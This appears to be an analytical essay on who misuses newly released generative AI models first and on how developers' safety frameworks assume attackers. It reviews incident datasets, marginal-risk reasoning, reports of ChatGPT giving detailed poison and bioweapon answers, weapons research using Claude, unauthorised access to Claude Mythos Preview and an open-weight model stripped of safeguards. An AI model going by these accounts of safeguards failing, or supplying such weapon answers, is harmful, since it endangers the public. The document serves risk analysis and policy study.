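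*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, covers 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository called AIAAIC. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. They found malicious use in 198 incidents, or 40%. Many of the others involved invented facts or undisclosed machine-written work, so counting all 499 as misuse would more than double the total.

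### A dataset that could show who was first

Researchers who want to know who misuses new models first should start from a list of releases instead of a list of incidents. A list of incidents leaves out every model without one, which makes misuse look more certain than it is. Researchers should choose the models in advance, including some with no known misuse, and search the same sources for the same length of time after each release.

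For each release, the dataset would need to record:

- every date on which people gained access, whether through a website, a leak or a download
- the earliest and latest dates on which each type of actor could have begun misusing the model, kept separate from the date of the news story
- who the misuser was, whom they were working for, and how sure the researchers are
- the evidence that this particular model was used, such as a confession or a leftover prompt
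- separate totals for files, victims and people responsible
- where the researchers looked, including the searches that found nothing

We can be certain that one type of actor came first only if the latest possible date of its first misuse is before the earliest possible date of the other's. 4chan users first misused Stable Diffusion no later than about a week after it leaked, but a state agency that nobody was watching could have misused it as early as the day it became available. No dataset could therefore prove that 4chan users came before every state. Records of thorough searches that found no early misuse by states are still worth keeping, because they could show that such misuse was unlikely.

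None of the existing collections records all this, and none lists a model's release date beside the incident. The AI Incident Database files some cases under "unknown deepfake technology", so no one can calculate the time between the model's release and its misuse. It has a field for whoever deployed the system, but in at least one case of deepfake pornography that field lists the platform X. OECD's *California Orders xAI to Halt Grok AI's Creation of Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026) has labels for the people affected, the type of harm and the system's task, but none for the people who typed the requests.

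| Dataset | Who acted | Which model |
|---|---|---|
| Marchal and colleagues | Noted where known, never tabulated | Noted where known, never tabulated |
| Li and colleagues | Not coded, only who was harmed | Type of output only |
| AI Incident Database | Deployer, sometimes a platform | Named if known |
| OECD | No label for the misuser | Type of task only |
| Resemble AI | In written descriptions only | Known for some files |

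The written descriptions of incidents can supply some of the missing information. For example, the five main items in Ahmed's bulletin for one week in August 2026 concern an undressing app, an investment scam that used the Australian prime minister's voice, a US congressman who posted fake videos of his opponent, bomb threats made to schools in a generated voice, and North Koreans who swapped their faces in job interviews. The type of actor is reasonably clear in every case except the bomb threats. The bulletin names the tool in two cases, the undressing app Kromix and Grok Imagine, which the congressman's posts credited, but it does not say which model Kromix runs on.

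On this small sample, the harder fact to establish is which model someone used, and without it the lag between release and misuse can't be measured. Providers of hosted models have that information for every account they ban. Marchal and colleagues suggest pooling anonymised data on misuse, as American aviation does with safety records. Such a pool could provide exact lags for hosted models, but it would not cover people who run an open-weight model at home.

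## Whom release decisions guard against, 2023 to 2026

Developers have to decide on each release without such a dataset. Since 2023, the largest have published policies that state how dangerous a model can become before they add safeguards or hold it back. Anthropic published its first in September of that year, and OpenAI followed in December. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve policies set thresholds for severe risks.

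Every threshold for misuse depends on an assumption about who will misuse the model. The policies that set these thresholds hardly mention the people who made fake nudes, spam and racist voice clips as soon as they had the tools.

### The misusers in the documents

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". For weapons, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. It can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop something new and highly dangerous.

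Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a similar pair of thresholds more fully. Someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree might make a known weapon, while a new weapon would take a team with millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. Anthropic also recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers guard against teams backed by the strongest states and against their own staff, including the chief executive, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

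Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise deals with severe risks. According to a newsletter's summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest version adds security against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These people might steal a model, a step that comes before misusing it.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models and recommended that the government monitor them. In August 2025 OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* alongside its open-weight gpt-oss models. To simulate an attacker, OpenAI researchers had fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology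 and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model below the High threshold, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

| Document | Actor | Skill | Resources | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known weapons | Novice outside any state | Basic technical background | Not stated | Biological or chemical terrorism |
| OpenAI, new weapons | Expert | Expert | Not stated | Possibly millions of deaths |
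| OpenAI, cyberattacks | Anyone malicious, including people acting alone | Not stated | Not stated | More and larger attacks, at worst on military or industrial systems |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Individual or group | Undergraduate science degree | Not stated | Catastrophic chemical or biological attack |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Team | Recent doctorates | Millions of dollars | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
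| Google DeepMind, stolen models | Insiders and non-state groups | Not stated | Considerable | Severe misuse after theft |
| NTIA, open weights | From makers of sexual fakes to rival states | Varies | Varies | From abuse of individuals to mass casualties |
| OpenAI, worst-case study | Attacker who retrains the model | Machine-learning expertise | Substantial computing power | Biological attacks and hacking |

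The companies describe skill more often than motive, but "novice" is still vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, points out that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 10 million people have the necessary background and one in a million of them wants to attack, a model that enables 0.01% of the 10 million gives an expected 0.001 people who are both willing and able. A model that enables all of them gives ten.

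The thresholds for cyberattacks describe the model's abilities but do not specify who the attacker is. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly refers to lower barriers for "malicious actors". Leaving the attacker unspecified is reasonable, given how varied the hackers in Anthropic's and Cisco Talos's cases were. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, even in its July 2026 version.

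### Marginal risk

A misuser matters to a release decision only if the new model lets him do something he could not easily do before. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that people should judge open-weight models by their marginal risk, measured against closed models and older technology. If R is the expected harm, then

marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(without the release).

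Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open foundation models. Fake nudes made with Stable Diffusion, which was released in August 2022, illustrate how the steps work.

1. **Identify the threat.** A man who cannot edit pictures wants a sexual image of a real woman. He makes it with the model, asks a forum for it or pays a website.
2. **Assess the existing risk.** It was already considerable. Face-swapping was nearly five years old, and users of one Telegram bot had shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women by July 2020.
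3. **Assess the existing defences.** OpenAI's filters largely kept pornography out of DALL-E 2, and big websites removed fakes. Neither measure affected someone with a private copy of DeepNude.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** By the end of 2024 people had uploaded more than 34,000 models tagged "Celebrity" to Civitai. Lakatos thought open-weight image models were the main reason for the growth of undressing services in 2023.
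5. **Ask how easily anyone can defend against it.** Stability AI could not recall the weights. Civitai removed models of real people in 2025, and users put thousands of them back online elsewhere. Payment companies and app stores can still make trouble for the commercial services.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Nobody counted victims in the same way before and after 2022, and another company might soon have published a similar model anyway.

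The added risk looks large, although nobody can quantify it. The added risk of biological weapons and cyberattacks was much less clear in 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier research was not sufficient to establish how much open-weight models contributed to it.

The answer also depends on what the new model is compared with. OpenAI's threshold for novices uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a model from looking harmless merely because the previous one was nearly as dangerous. If five releases in a row each raised a risk by 10%, each step would look small, but the total rise would be 61%.

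Both companies also allow comparisons with their current competitors. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on such a comparison. These conditions make the argument harder to abuse, but a careless competitor can still lead other developers to lower their standards.

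### Why the first misuser may be the wrong guide

Trolls can misuse a model within days of its release because they need only an audience. Someone planning a mass killing has to find materials, learn to handle them and avoid the police, and may act only once, years after the release. A developer that based its safeguards on the first week's misuse would be prepared for pranks but not for mass killings.

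OpenAI similarly says in a footnote that experience with past releases is an important source of information, but that new kinds of severe risk may call for safeguards against harms that have never happened. A developer that waited for the first documented case would learn of the danger only after people had died.

The historical record is also too short to show that such attacks won't happen. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has a 91% chance of not happening in nine years, roughly the time since the first face-swapping videos. The relevant record is even shorter, because the early models could not have helped anyone make a weapon.

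Rare events can still dominate the expected harm. An attack that would kill 10,000 people and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year accounts for ten expected deaths a year, whereas nobody died because 4chan users made a film star's voice read *Mein Kampf*. A policy that can stop a release also needs few triggers, because almost any image or voice model will attract some trolls, and a company that stopped a release over every foreseeable prank would release almost none of these models.

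This argument is a sound defence of thresholds for severe harm, but it is hard to test, as is the claim that states secretly misuse every new model first. A year without an attack is equally consistent with a small risk, a negligible risk and a successful safeguard. Developers therefore have to rely on tests of what a model can do and on expert judgement about who would use it.

### What the thresholds left out

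The danger from rare attackers does not justify ignoring common ones. OpenAI uses five tests to decide which abilities to track: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The harm from fake nudes is plausible and measurable, and arguably impossible to remedy, since a victim may never get every copy removed. But it probably isn't severe or new by OpenAI's definitions. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It counts a harm as new if nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and the DeepNude app was already on sale in 2019.

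Political persuasion also did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, so OpenAI dropped it in April 2025. Misuse by propagandists, who had worried OpenAI most when it staged the release of GPT-2, therefore no longer counted towards the thresholds that could delay a model. OpenAI still bans political manipulation and investigates influence operations.

Anthropic similarly leaves lesser harms to its usage policy. A usage policy mostly lets a company act against customers after they have misused a model, whereas a threshold can hold the model back before anyone misuses it. Companies can still choose to hold models back over lesser harms, as OpenAI and Meta did with their voice models.

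xAI, the developer of Grok, was one of the twelve companies in METR's comparison. Its policy on severe risks did not prevent the flood of sexualised pictures that followed the launch of Grok's one-click image editor. Preventing much of that abuse would have required only a look at what users were already asking Grok for, not a forecast of rare catastrophes.

The record of early misuse is therefore most useful for planning the first weeks of a release. It shows who is likely to try to misuse a model, what they will ask for and which easily added safeguards might discourage them. It is a poor basis for deciding whether a model could help someone kill thousands of people.

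### Hundreds of questions about poisons

In July 2026 the public got some evidence about the lone novice described in the weapons thresholds. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation dated 25 July reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that some had received detailed answers.

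Pearl (2026), in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, adds that OpenAI said most of the questions concerned poisons. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers cases to the police when it sees a credible danger.

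The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5 high-risk in summer 2025 because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards. OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers.

These reports show that people ask such questions and that OpenAI's safeguards sometimes failed, but not why they asked. A question about poison could come from a murderer, a novelist, a student or someone testing the chatbot. CybersecAsia notes the same uncertainty about similar requests to other companies' chatbots.

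The reports also don't establish that the users were novices. Employees said a high school biology student could follow some of the answers, but that only describes how difficult the answers were. An attack also requires more than an answer, and some of the information was probably available elsewhere. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots, while The Decoder treats the added risk as an open question.

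Suppose there were 500 users. If 1% of them intended harm and one in ten of those could carry it out, the expected number of capable attackers would be 0.5. If 0.1% intended harm and one in 100 of those could carry it out, it would be 0.005. These estimates differ by a factor of 100, and the number of questions cannot show which is closer to the truth.

Asking a question is misuse under the definition used here only if the person uses the answer, or intends to use it, in a way that puts others at risk. The reports therefore do not identify a first misuser. They do suggest a gap in the thresholds, because someone could murder a relative by poison with a chatbot's help and still fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

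### Working scientists and weapons engineers

Novices who state their purpose plainly are also the easiest users to catch. In September 2026 Anthropic observed that open malice often indicates an unsophisticated user, because more capable users can make their work look like ordinary science. It described five cases, all involving working scientists, in which people had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons.

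Anthropic did not claim that these scientists meant harm. The same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and Anthropic could not tell which purpose the work served. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "potential plots", which is stronger than Anthropic's account. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

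Anthropic's biological filter shows how assumptions about who will misuse a model shape its safeguards. Anthropic designed the filter mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. It kept one researcher studying a dangerous form of bird flu on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. But it barely interfered with two projects on toxins, because they involved experts and new compounds. Anthropic concluded that it should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

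The same report has clearer evidence of misuse in conventional weapons. Anthropic described six cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. A team in Russia, probably freelance, worked on armed drones. In the four cases that involved developing weapons, the users already had the expertise and the hardware. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a separate threshold for conventional weapons, so these skilled teams fit neither the description of the novice nor that of the maker of biological weapons.

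### Claude Mythos Preview and its uninvited users

Anthropic also vetted users of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, got access so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

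A handful of outsiders got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The Next Web describes them as members of a private Discord channel that gathers information about unreleased AI models. One was reportedly a partial insider who worked for an Anthropic contractor. There is no public evidence that they worked for a criminal group or a state.

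The group used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity purposes, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). This claim comes from Bloomberg's unnamed source, and the other news reports repeat it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says the source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. Those are good evidence that the group had access, but they can't prove that it never used the model for cybersecurity. Anyone in the group would also have had a reason to describe its use as harmless.

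Anthropic's later findings are consistent with the harmless account. In September, it reported finding no malicious cyber activity on Mythos. The only misuse case involving a Mythos- or Fable-class model was illicit distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's output. But Anthropic could report only what it had detected. On the public evidence, the Discord group were the first people known to have used Mythos without authorisation, but not the first documented to have misused it.

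The incident still exposed a weakness in restricted releases. OpenAI's framework lists three ways to argue that malicious users won't cause severe harm with a model: it refuses to help them, monitoring stops them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. With Mythos, the limit on who had access failed on the first day, and the group reportedly still had access two weeks later. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) points out that the group got access before the American government's cyber-defence agency.

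David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. If *n* people each have a chance *q* of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 4,000 people and a chance of one in 1,000 each, that is 98%. With a chance of one in 10,000 each, it is still 33%.

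Lindner also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. This is a guess. A state agency has more skill and more reason to try, and it would keep any access secret, but the hobbyists' success proves only that entry was possible.

A few curious people with access are still much less dangerous than a public release, and the companies had time to fix their software. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out that one of its own upcoming models had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Its 2025 framework calls for halting further development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

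Developers cannot choose who uses an open-weight model. *Research Sheds New Light On DeepSeek’s Safety Risks* (Wright, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a startup released a version of a new DeepSeek model with its safeguards removed, within a week of the original. Pearl suggests that uncensored models could have the abilities of the most worrying hosted models of 2026 in perhaps two years. If he is right, restricting the release of such a hosted model gives defenders about that long to fix the flaws it can find.
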